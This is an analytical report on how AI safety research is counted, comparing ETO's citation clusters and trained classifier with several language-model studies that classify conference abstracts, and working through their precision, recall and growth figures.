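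ETO, which now runs the Map, has since reduced this problem. Its staff run the algorithm five times, drop any citation link whose two papers end up in the same cluster in fewer than three of the runs, and then cluster the papers again. ETO reports that fewer than 1% of papers now switch clusters between runs.

Updates still cause larger changes. In December 2023 the Map gained several databases but lost CNKI, a large index of Chinese research, as ETO's *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* explains. In December 2025 ETO replaced all the clusters. According to its *Big changes to the Map of Science*, it did this because some of the old clusters had mixed very different subjects when one paper happened to cite another. The new clusters group papers that cite one another and also have similar titles and abstracts. They don't correspond one-to-one with the old ones, so the replacement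 numbers that Toner and Acharya published are out of date too.

Anyone who wanted to extend the count to 2026 would have to repeat the whole procedure on different clusters, and wouldn't know how much of any increase came from the new method. Outsiders can't rebuild the old clusters either, because CSET's licences don't allow it to publish the underlying data.

The new method is also slow to form clusters for new topics, a drawback in a field that changes quickly. ETO forms the clusters from papers at least 1,000 days old, then adds each newer paper to the cluster it is most closely connected to. It last re-formed the clusters in summer 2025, so they should be based on papers published before roughly the end of 2022. Most research on jailbreaking chatbots came later and would have had little chance to form its own cluster.

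### What the Map offers now

The Map now sorts its papers into nearly 92,000 clusters. Since April 2026, each cluster has had a short title and a one-sentence summary written by a language model. Before that, users had to work out a cluster's subject from a number and a list of key concepts. Users can filter clusters by subject, country, organisation and growth, then download the results as a spreadsheet.

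By default, the AI safety filter selects clusters in which at least 10% of the papers from the past five years are about safety, but users can change the percentage. Combined with the filter for AI papers, it does in seconds roughly what Toner and Acharya did with their keyword lists. But the safety filter relies on ETO's classifier, so a count made this way would include the classifier's mistakes and couldn't serve as an independent check on it.

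ETO advises against using the Map to study how a field's topics have changed over time, and warns that data for the latest one or two years are incomplete. Cluster sizes cover only the past five years, so adding them up gives a rolling total, which can't show the year growth began.

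## A trained classifier: the Emerging Technology Observatory's estimates

A cluster count misses safety papers in clusters on other subjects. A classifier avoids this problem because it labels each paper separately. ETO runs one over the English-language AI articles in CSET's merged corpus, which now contains more than 280 million articles on every subject. ETO's *Introducing Research Almanac* presented the classifier as new in May 2023. The widely quoted figure that safety makes up 2% of AI research comes from this classifier, although ETO's latest tables imply a share closer to 3%.

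### A broad definition with some notable exceptions

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Its reasoning is that a system that works well in the laboratory may still fail in use, where it may receive unfamiliar data or inputs designed to fool it.

The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and ways of giving a system goals that its designers find hard to specify. It also covers testing systems in the settings where people will use them, and research on systems that work alongside people. ETO normally leaves out:

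- research agendas, polls of researchers and bibliometric studies
- most work on privacy
- philosophical arguments about what fairness or ethics requires (methods for building a particular idea of fairness into a system do count)
- uses of AI against dangers in other fields, such as crime or attacks on computer networks
- general improvements in accuracy or efficiency

Public-policy papers are less likely to qualify, because they mostly concern the incentives of people who build AI rather than the systems themselves. Safety must also be a paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough. If a paper's relevance is unclear, the annotator should answer no.

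The inclusions probably affect the total far more than the exclusions do. Robustness and interpretability made up about three-quarters of the relevant papers in Toner and Acharya's clusters, and ETO also counts bias and distribution shift. But some of the excluded papers matter a great deal to readers with a narrower idea of safety. Taken literally, the rule against research agendas could exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which mainly proposed problems for others to work on.

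The boundary also divides ordinary machine learning research. A paper on keeping an image classifier accurate in fog counts as safety research and one on making it more accurate in general does not, but many papers do both.

### Rules that vote on papers

To build the classifier, ETO collected papers that might concern AI safety, drawing on AI papers in its corpus and on recent safety-related conferences, workshops and online repositories. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each paper as relevant or irrelevant. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these papers, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time.

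That agreement is weaker than it sounds. About 31% of the labelled papers were relevant, as a calculation below shows, and two people who each picked 31% of the papers at random would agree on 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%, of them. The annotators' agreement was only about two-fifths of the way from 57% to 100%, so the label for many papers depended on who read them.

Since 2,806 labels is not many for training a classifier, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers. Reading those at two minutes each would have taken 500 hours, so ETO used weak supervision, in which people write rough rules that label papers automatically. Each rule, called a labelling function, marks a paper as relevant to AI safety, marks it as irrelevant, or gives it no label. One rule might mark as relevant any paper whose abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might mark as irrelevant any whose abstract contains "road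 safety".

ETO wrote 83 rules. Of these, 69 matched keywords, text patterns or ranges of years against a paper's title, abstract, venue or publication date. The other 14 relied on groups of papers with similar wording. ETO tried the rules on a development set, which was 15% of the papers, and kept only those that were right at least 74% of the time. Nearly every paper in that set received a vote from at least one rule, and the average paper received more than five votes. The rules conflicted on about a tenth of the papers.

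Software called Snorkel Flow combined the votes into a label for each paper, called "weak" because some of the labels would be wrong. ETO then used these labels to train a logistic regression, which adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the sum into a probability. The trained model can flag papers that none of the rules match, because it also uses other features that tend to occur in papers with a "safety" label.

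ETO measured precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8% on the validation set, which was a further 15% of the papers. If the hand-labelled papers were split in the same proportions as the rest, this set contained about 420 of them, including about 130 relevant ones. That would make each score uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction.

The method takes much less work than labelling every paper by hand, but it still has the weaknesses of a keyword search. Most of the rules match text that someone at ETO thought of in 2023 or earlier, and ETO's change log records no retraining of the safety classifier since. Papers on newer topics may use words that none of the rules match.

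### Publication year as evidence

ETO included publication year among its rules because it expected the year to help separate safety papers from unrelated ones. This is sensible for sorting papers, because a 1998 paper that mentions "alignment" is very unlikely to be about AI safety. But it's a problem for finding out when the field grew, since the classifier may flag fewer old papers partly because they are old.

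Suppose the wording of an abstract contributes −0.3 to the logistic regression's sum, and a publication year of 2020 or later adds 0.5. A paper with that abstract published in 2019 would have a sum of −0.3, which converts to a probability of 43%, so the classifier would not flag it. The same paper published in 2021 would have a sum of 0.2 and a probability of 55%, so the classifier would flag it. A count made this way would rise in 2020 even if researchers kept writing the same papers.

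Removing the year from the final model wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the year rules would still have influenced the weak labels. The regression could learn to give more weight to words that were popular in the years those rules favoured.

ETO doesn't document how many rules used years, which years they covered or whether those rules counted for or against papers. It also doesn't say whether the final model uses the year directly, or how precision and recall vary over time. Without those details, nobody outside ETO can tell whether there is an effect or how large it is.

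Between 2017 and 2022, the number of papers ETO flagged as safety research grew by 315%, to 4.15 times its starting level, while the number of AI papers grew to 2.21 times its starting level. Safety's share of AI papers therefore rose by a factor of 1.88. A change in the classifier's error rates could explain that whole rise if, for example, recall had climbed from 50% to 80% while precision fell from 80% to 68%. So large a drift seems unlikely in five years. A drift half that size is easier to believe, and would still make the field's growth look considerably faster than it was.

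Drift of this kind can also be measured. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, tested an earlier CSET classifier, which recognised AI papers in general, on arXiv papers from each year. Between 2010 and 2019, its precision rose from 64% to 87% and its recall from 63% to 89%. These changes had nearly opposite effects on the number of papers flagged, so that number would have grown at almost the same rate as the actual number of AI papers over the full period. The effects cancelled out less over shorter periods. The paper's figures imply that the classifier would have overstated the growth of AI research from 2013 to 2018 by about 17%.

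Dunham and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the training data, most of which came from recent years. They advise anyone studying trends to compare a single model with separate models for different periods. ETO reports no such comparison for safety.

### Why 45,000 flagged papers may not mean 41,000 relevant ones

In the edition covering 2018 to 2023, ETO counted about 45,000 safety papers. The obvious correction is to multiply by precision and divide by recall:

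45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 41,000

This assumes that the classifier performs as well on the whole corpus as it did on the validation set. The arithmetic below, based on ETO's own scores, shows that the classifier's performance on the two must differ.

Along with precision and recall, ETO gives two F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean). For relevant papers it was 76.3%, and the plain average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant papers was 82.5%. The score for irrelevant papers must therefore have been 2 × 82.5 − 76.3 = 88.7%. Only one mixture of papers fits all these figures. Scaled to 1,000 validation papers, it looks like this:

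| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| Irrelevant | 91 | 600 | 691 |
| Total | 338 | 662 | 1,000 |

Recalculating from the counts gives a precision of 73.1% (247 / 338) and a recall of 79.9% (247 / 309). The recall differs from the published figure only because of rounding. The 309 relevant papers made up about 31% of the validation set, and the classifier wrongly flagged 91 of the 691 irrelevant ones, or 13%.

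If 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers from the full corpus were relevant and the classifier flagged 13% of the other 98,000, it would produce more than 12,700 false positives and flag about 14% of all AI papers. It actually flags 2% or 3%, so its false-positive rate in the corpus must be far below 13%.

The false-positive rate is lower here because ETO chose many of the validation papers for looking as if they might be about safety, which makes them hard to classify. A typical AI paper, on spotting tumours or recommending films, is much easier to reject. The lower rate also means that the validation precision doesn't apply to the corpus. Nearly all the papers in the corpus are irrelevant, so small differences in the false-positive rate change precision a lot. The next table assumes that ETO's 2% is accurate and that recall stays at 79.8%.

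| Share of irrelevant papers flagged | Precision | Relevant papers, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 54,000 |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43,000 |
| 1% | 51% | 29,000 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 14,000 |

The figure of 41,000 is correct only if the rate is about 0.55%, and there is no particular reason to expect that. If the classifier flagged 3% of AI papers instead of 2%, the same four rates would still give a wide range, from 29,000 to 55,000 relevant papers. Recall may also differ in the full corpus, since ETO measured it on the same unusual set.

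CSET's work on recognising AI papers shows that a classifier can be much less accurate on papers from new sources than in validation. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, trained a classifier on arXiv papers and got 96% accuracy on other arXiv papers. On papers from 13 leading AI conferences, where the expected answer was always "AI", it was only 73% accurate. A classifier trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT models reached 82%. The 96% was partly due to the mix of papers. In the arXiv data that Dunham and colleagues used, nine in ten papers weren't about AI, so a program that always answered "not AI" would have been 90% accurate.

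Labelling a random sample of papers would settle the question of precision. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes CSET's newer classifiers for papers on large language models and chip design. The researchers labelled random samples and found precision of 88% for language models and 86% for chip design. ETO has published no equivalent test for safety, the topic with the most disputed boundaries.

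Outsiders could run the test. CSET publishes the safety classifier's decisions on AI papers from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and ETO updates the dataset monthly. Two people could label 400 randomly chosen flagged papers in a couple of days each and estimate precision to within five percentage points. Estimating recall would take much longer.

### Three editions, and a share that is no longer 2%

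ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years.

| Years covered | Flagged papers | Growth, first year to last | Safety share of AI papers | Share with American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | no total given | about 3% (implied) | 21% |

ETO's safety page lists each country's number of papers and rounded share of the world total for 2019 to 2024. The United States has 11,829 papers, or 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. Given the rounding and other countries' shares, the total should be between 55,000 and 57,500.

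The same calculation gives an estimate for AI as a whole. ETO lists 459,932 Chinese AI papers, or 25% of the total, and 261,681 American ones, or 14%. These figures imply a total of 1.80 to 1.88 million AI papers, which roughly matches ETO's statement that nearly 200,000 papers on medical uses make up about a tenth of AI research. Dividing the safety total by the AI total gives a safety share of 2.9% to 3.2%.

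The share may have passed 2.5% an edition earlier. The 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023 would round to 2% only if there were more than 1.8 million AI papers in those years. ETO had counted only about 1.2 million for 2017 to 2022. Moving that window forward a year at the same growth rate gives about 1.4 million, which would make the safety share about 3.2%. ETO's databases may have added many more AI papers in the meantime, or "about 2%" may have been a loose description, but the figure is out of date in either case.

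The jump from 30,000 to 45,000 flagged papers is also suspiciously large. The first edition covers 2017 to 2022, and the second covers 2018 to 2023. If the counts for the shared years hadn't changed, the second edition would have to include more than 15,000 papers from 2023 alone, which is more than half the total for the previous six years. ETO does report an especially big increase in 2023. But it also keeps adding older papers to its corpus, and the latest years in any edition are incomplete, so some of the extra 15,000 probably date from before 2023.

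The growth rates are similar, at 315% and 312%, or about a third per year, but they come from the same classifier, so any bias connected with publication year would affect both. Each rate also depends entirely on the first and last years of its period.

In the newest edition, safety papers grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. AI papers as a whole grew by 35%, 119% and 212% in the same countries. The increase in India could be real, since it began from a low base. It could also mean that the classifier is flagging more applied papers that describe a model as "explainable". The random sample described above should include enough Indian papers to check this.

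### Where did the American papers go?

The American share of safety papers fell from 40% to 30% to 21% in successive editions of ETO's estimates. Some of the fall comes from changes in ETO's data, so it does not by itself show that the United States is losing its lead.

In October 2025 ETO changed how it assigns papers to countries. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, its earlier country data came mostly from outside suppliers and contained errors. ETO built its own system to match authors' institutions to countries, which added 3.5 million country affiliations but lowered some publication counts. In the same update it dropped Web of Science, losing about 7% of its publications, fairly evenly across regions and fields.

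The number of American papers is more informative here than the share, because faster growth in other countries can reduce the share without reducing the number. The earlier figures imply 12,000 American papers (40% of 30,000) and 13,500 (30% of 45,000). The newest edition, the first with the new affiliations, has 11,829. The number ought to have risen, because 2024 replaced 2018 and American output was growing. Losing 7% of publications would explain a drop only to about 12,600, so the new affiliations probably removed some American papers as well.

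If the American count had stayed at 13,500, the American share in the newest edition would have been 24%. So at least three points of the nine-point fall from 30% to 21% appear to be due to changes in the data. The other six are consistent with faster growth elsewhere, if the increase in the world total is real.

ETO published the 30% figure before the new affiliations, so they can't explain the earlier fall from 40%. During that fall, China's share stayed at 12% and Europe's fell only from 19% to 18%, so the ten points went to other parts of the world or to papers with no known country. ETO counts papers without affiliations in the world total but not for any country. A rise in such papers would lower every country's share, but China's and Europe's hardly changed. The most likely explanation is a mixture of missing affiliations and real growth outside the United States.

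Comparing the fraction of each country's own AI papers that are about safety also reduces the effect of affiliation errors, because the errors then affect both the numerator and the denominator. For the United States, this fraction was about 5.6% in the first edition and 4.5% in the newest. Semafor reported 5% for 2017 to 2021. For the rest of the world, including papers with no known country, it rose from about 1.8% to 2.8%. The American fraction is still higher, but it has fallen by about a fifth.

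Even this comparison is imperfect, because American safety papers grew faster than American AI papers within the newest edition, so the American fraction should have gone up between editions, not down. A better test would compare the old and new data for the same year. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives yearly paper counts by country for AI as a whole and selected subfields, and ETO released a version in December 2024, before the change. Comparing the two versions' counts of American AI papers for a year such as 2020 would show how much the new affiliations changed the count without any change in research.

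### How ETO decides what counts as AI

The safety share also depends on the number of AI papers, which comes from other classifiers. ETO trained several models on arXiv papers, using as labels the subject categories that authors choose and arXiv's editors revise. The models are versions of SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers and their citations. One recognises AI in general, and three others recognise computer vision, language processing and robotics. ETO counts a paper as AI if any of these four models flags it.

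Because ETO uses arXiv's categories, nobody has to write a definition of AI. When researchers start to regard a new technique as part of the field, they file their papers under the relevant categories, and ETO can retrain its models. Agreeing on a written definition is hard. Dunham and colleagues recount that the publisher Elsevier cut 800,000 candidate AI terms down to 797 and asked outside experts to comment, but the experts couldn't agree on a common set.

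arXiv contains little medicine, philosophy or social science, so a model trained on it has few examples from those fields. This could affect the safety count because ETO counts a paper as AI safety only if it also counts the paper as AI. ETO could therefore leave out a philosopher's article on machine ethics even if it was relevant to AI safety.

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham measured 89% precision and 87% recall for the general AI model on arXiv papers in *Identifying AI Research* (2023). Its recall on papers from leading AI conferences was 81%. Some of the misses were reasonable, such as a study of the Silk Road online drug market from a conference on the World Wide Web. If the AI model finds 81% of AI papers, the safety classifier finds 80% of the safety papers among them, and their errors are unrelated, the two together find about 65% of safety papers. This lowers the count of safety papers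 more than their share of AI papers, because the missing AI papers also make the denominator smaller.

Schoeberl and colleagues also compared four ways of finding AI papers published since 2010. A search for 139 English and Chinese keywords found 2.49 million papers, and the arXiv-trained model found 2.71 million. These totals differ by 9%, but the keyword search found only half of the model's papers. Together, the four methods found five million papers, of which only about 595,000 were found by all four. Similar totals are therefore poor evidence that two methods are measuring the same field.

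Keyword lists also tend to include more research that merely uses AI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) searched Scopus for 203 terms such as "neural network" and "computer vision". It found about 5.2 million AI publications from 2000 to 2024, with more than 600,000 in 2024 alone. ETO's figures average about 300,000 a year for 2019 to 2024, even though its corpus includes preprints. If ETO's AI total were 50% larger, the same 56,000 safety papers would make up 2% of AI research instead of 3%.

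## Language models that read conference abstracts

ETO needed 2,806 hand-labelled papers and 83 rules to train its classifier. A general-purpose language model needs neither, because it can follow a definition written in ordinary English. To find what share of a conference's papers concern safety, a researcher can send the model each accepted paper's title and abstract along with the definition, have it choose a category, and count the results.

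Language models make it practical to sort every paper by its abstract, not just those that match a keyword. A public tracker that launched in 2026 covers 55,794 papers. At two minutes per abstract, one person would need about 1,860 hours to sort them, or roughly a year of full-time work.

### From 9 papers to 999

The tracker covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its creators had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, put each paper in one of four classes:

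- AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and on the most capable systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model flagged 2,328 papers as safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. It then assigned each one to one of 17 subfields and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Flagged as safety | Accepted papers | Safety share |
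|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of flagged papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. Part of that rise came from the conferences accepting more papers on every subject. Since the number of safety papers is the number of accepted papers times the safety share, the growth splits into two factors:

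999 / 9 = (11,979 / 2,701) × (8.34% / 0.333%)

111 ≈ 4.4 × 25

If the safety share had stayed at its 2019 level, conference growth alone would have raised the number of safety papers from 9 to about 40.

The factor of 4.4 understates how much the conferences grew, because NeurIPS 2026 hasn't happened yet and NeurIPS supplied over two-fifths of the 2025 papers. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did in 2025, with the same safety share as the other two conferences, the 2026 total will be about 1,440 safety papers, a 160-fold rise. Leaving out NeurIPS should affect the safety share much less, since the share was similar at all three conferences in the tracker's data.

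### Why nine is a poor baseline

The tracker covers every accepted paper, so it has no sampling error in the usual sense. But the number of safety papers in 2019 depended partly on luck, because a few different decisions by reviewers, or by authors about where to submit, would have changed it noticeably.

A common way to allow for this is to treat the count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events happen in a fixed period. For a count of nine, the 95% interval for the underlying average is about 4 to 17. Dividing 999 by each end of that interval gives a rise of between about 58-fold and 240-fold. The same interval gives a rise in share of between 13-fold and 55-fold.

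The model's mistakes could matter just as much. If it wrongly flagged one in every thousand irrelevant papers, two or three of the nine papers from 2019 would be errors, compared with about 11 of the 999 from 2026, and the true rise would be more than 111-fold. If it instead missed five safety papers from 2019 and none from 2026, the true rise would be 71-fold.

Starting one year later gives a 38-fold rise in number and a 12-fold rise in share. The 101 papers from 2023 are a much more reliable baseline. Since then the number has risen tenfold (about 8 to 12 by the same Poisson calculation) and the share 5.5-fold. The biggest one-year jump was from 2023 to 2024, when the share nearly tripled. Authors submitted most of the 2024 papers between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, a year or so after the release of ChatGPT.

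### Subfields and authors

Interpretability was the largest subfield, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which means training a model to act on people's intentions or preferences, was second with 457. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Some topics that safety researchers often discuss hardly appear in the tracker. It has nine papers on control (preventing harm even from a system that is working against its operators), five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait in order to study it), and two on AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should respect). Many people who work on these topics publish reports, preprints and blog posts instead of conference papers. The language model also had to assign each paper to one subfield, so it may have filed some control papers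 under monitoring, which has 53.

To see who wrote the flagged papers, the tracker's creators searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed tie to a name on the list. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 papers. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120, and no other philanthropic funder was credited in more than ten.

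In 2026, 150 of 954 papers (16%) had such a tie, compared with about 450 of 1,350 (a third) in earlier years combined. The 2026 count leaves out 45 ICML papers whose titles had changed too much for the creators to find the full text. The creators describe the ecosystem's share as "slightly shrinking", but by these figures it has halved. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to explain the drop.

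Papers without a confirmed tie rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026 and account for about 85% of the growth. Safety may have attracted many researchers from the rest of machine learning, or the model may be counting some ordinary language-model research as safety. Every company that sells a chatbot has to train it to follow instructions, so a paper on doing this more cheaply could be classified as "alignment training" even if its authors never thought about safety.

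Human labels would help to settle this, but the tracker's creators don't report comparing the model's labels with any. They say that they adjusted the prompt until it classified papers fairly by their own criteria, and they publish the prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper. That lets anyone look for mistakes, but it doesn't give an error rate. One person could check the early years in under four hours by reading the abstracts of the 114 papers that the model flagged from 2019 to 2022.

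### A second count with almost the same categories

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a similar design to study whether safety research addresses racial harm, and found no safety abstract that named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva's corpus contains 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from ten conferences: the big three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on computational linguistics, and three on ethics and society.

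A DeepSeek model first sorted every paper into one of four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics in uncertain cases. This screening kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers. A second DeepSeek model then read the abstracts of those papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words and classified safety or ethics as the paper's main goal, one of several equal goals or a side note. Dropping the papers where safety or ethics was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

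The safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers). The tracker's figures for the same years are 0.7%, 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1%.

The two counts match closely but are far from independent. Both used DeepSeek models and four classes with nearly identical names, and Silva's 19 subfields include all 17 of the tracker's. About 59% of Silva's papers come from the tracker's three conferences. The agreement mostly shows that models given similar instructions and papers produce similar totals.

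Agreement on the total also hides differences in how the two counts divide it up.

| Subfield | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | 101 (4%) | 28 (1%) |
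| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up a quarter of the papers in each count. The tracker splits that quarter almost evenly, whereas Silva counted more than three times as many red-teaming papers as adversarial robustness papers. The counts also differ for the early years. Silva found that more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models, while the tracker's largest subfield at the time was adversarial robustness. A likely reason is that Silva classified attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and counted adversarial robustness as safety only for language models and agents.

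Silva goes too far in concluding from the 28 papers in the table's fifth row that research on catastrophic risk is nearly absent from these conferences. Each paper has only one main subfield, and some researchers study interpretability or oversight because they worry about catastrophe.

### How far do two models agree?

Silva tested the labels more thoroughly than the tracker's creators did. A model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4, repeated both stages on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the calculation for ETO's annotators:

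κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, after weighting to the full corpus. Kappa was 0.89, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note in the paper. Kappa was only 0.46 for that question, because most papers passed the test and chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

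One of the study's two authors then labelled the cases where the models disagreed. The author's labels matched those of the study's model in 29 of 34 disagreements about side notes, but in only 12 of 30 about whether to keep a paper. In the other 18, the model kept a paper that the author would have dropped, as expected given the instruction to keep doubtful papers.

None of this measures precision or recall. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, and two models trained on much the same text could easily make the same mistake.

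The weak label changes the growth rate a good deal. Silva reports that the screened share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year, and concludes that the trend doesn't depend on the second stage. That is true of the rise in percentage points but not of the ratio. Adding 1.5 points to each share turns a thirteenfold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold rise, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

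The second stage removed about three-quarters of the screened safety papers from 2020 but only a fifth of those from 2025. Most early papers may have treated safety as a minor concern, or the model may detect a safety motive more easily when authors describe it in current terms.

### Moving reliability and fairness elsewhere

Both counts put explainability, reliability and fairness in other classes, which lowers the safety total a good deal. Silva matched 4,317 papers by title with those in an earlier study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), and compared the screening results with that study's classes. Of the 1,882 papers that the earlier study had classed as safety, Silva's model put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability and explainability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics.

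The two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers. Much of their disagreement about safety papers comes from the earlier study's broader definition of safety, which includes robustness, verification and all explainability. Some of the papers that were reclassified as general machine learning used safety terms in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

The choice of classes affects the growth rate even more than the total. Silva's ethics papers went from 4.6% of the corpus in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025. Adding them to the safety papers gives a combined share of 5.1% in 2020 and 12.4% in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase, compared with 13-fold for safety papers alone. Chalkidis and Søgaard used keywords and found a share close to 12.4% for 2025, although their count includes work on factual accuracy, which Silva classifies as reliability.

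### Keywords first, then a language model

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, excluding the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv papers because they haven't gone through peer review and including them might have counted the same work twice.

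A keyword search kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, all collected from surveys of the two fields. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then read those papers in batches of eight and kept the 6,442 whose main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics.

Gemini was prompted to name the field, but the published breakdown is based on the keywords. There were 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords ("pure safety"), 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords ("pure ethics") and 609 that matched both ("mixed"). Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

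The pure safety papers are 2.8% of the corpus, or 3.4% with the mixed ones. Silva's narrower definition gives 3.1%, so the broader definition made little difference to the overall share. This is partly because about half of Roytburg and Miller's corpus comes from computational linguistics, and it lacks two of the largest conferences from the year with the highest safety share.

Recall can't exceed that of the keyword stage, because Gemini received only the papers that passed it. Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers, a third each from safety, ethics and unrelated research. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers. Recall is probably lower on other papers, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

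They also report that 41% of the papers that weren't about safety matched a safety keyword. If that were the rate for ordinary papers, the keywords would have matched at least 41% of NeurIPS papers, but they matched only 13%. The difference may be because the 41% includes ethics papers.

The two stages also worked very differently from one conference to another. Gemini accepted 98% of the ICLR papers that had passed the keyword filter but only 53% of the NeurIPS papers, although the two conferences publish similar research. This gap makes comparisons between conferences risky, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain it.

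Two people labelled 120 papers to check Gemini's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with Gemini on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but that is the share of papers they agreed on (111 of 120). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and would be about 0.85 if each person accepted about half the papers, which is still good. This is the most direct human check in any of these studies, but it covers only papers that had already matched a keyword, so it doesn't test the ones the keywords missed.

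### Counting selected companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) selected papers by institution rather than by conference. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 that had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities.

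Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, through a search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so Anthropic's research and some of OpenAI's came from the companies' websites. This added company reports and research blog posts, which conference counts leave out.

Their filter for safety and reliability first searched for very general words, including "control", "evaluation", "testing" and "bias", and matched about half the papers. An OpenAI model then rejected around two-thirds of those, leaving 1,178 papers, or 12.5% of the total. Their definition of safety and reliability covers every stage from training to everyday use, and includes privacy, security and fairness.

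The share was 15% for the companies and 12% for the universities. The row labelled "All Generative AI" in the published table appears to leave out the safety papers. It adds up to 8,261 papers, 1,178 short of the full 9,439. Dividing by that row's figures would give the companies a share of 18% instead of 15%.

Strauss and colleagues report no check against human labels. They also call the classifying model o3-mini in the main text, GPT-4o-mini in a chart note and o4-mini in part of the appendix. Nobody could repeat the count exactly without knowing which one they used.

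The 12.5% applies only to generative AI research at eleven prominent institutions, several of which are known for their safety work. This sample is reasonable for the study's aim of comparing companies with universities. Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion.

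### One definition for every year

The main advantage of having a language model sort whole proceedings is that it applies the same written definition to every paper from every year, and the denominator is the number of accepted papers. Neither the definition nor the denominator depends on which databases a project could license or on a separate classifier for AI papers. The definition is also easy to change, since anyone with the abstracts can edit the prompt and run it again.

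A yearly count only works if the prompt stays fixed. *The Guardrail* is a similar tool that sorts papers from arXiv, NeurIPS and ICLR. Its developer acknowledges false positives and false negatives and is still revising the prompts. That is sensible for a tool that helps people find papers, but in a yearly count each revision would require sorting all the earlier papers again.

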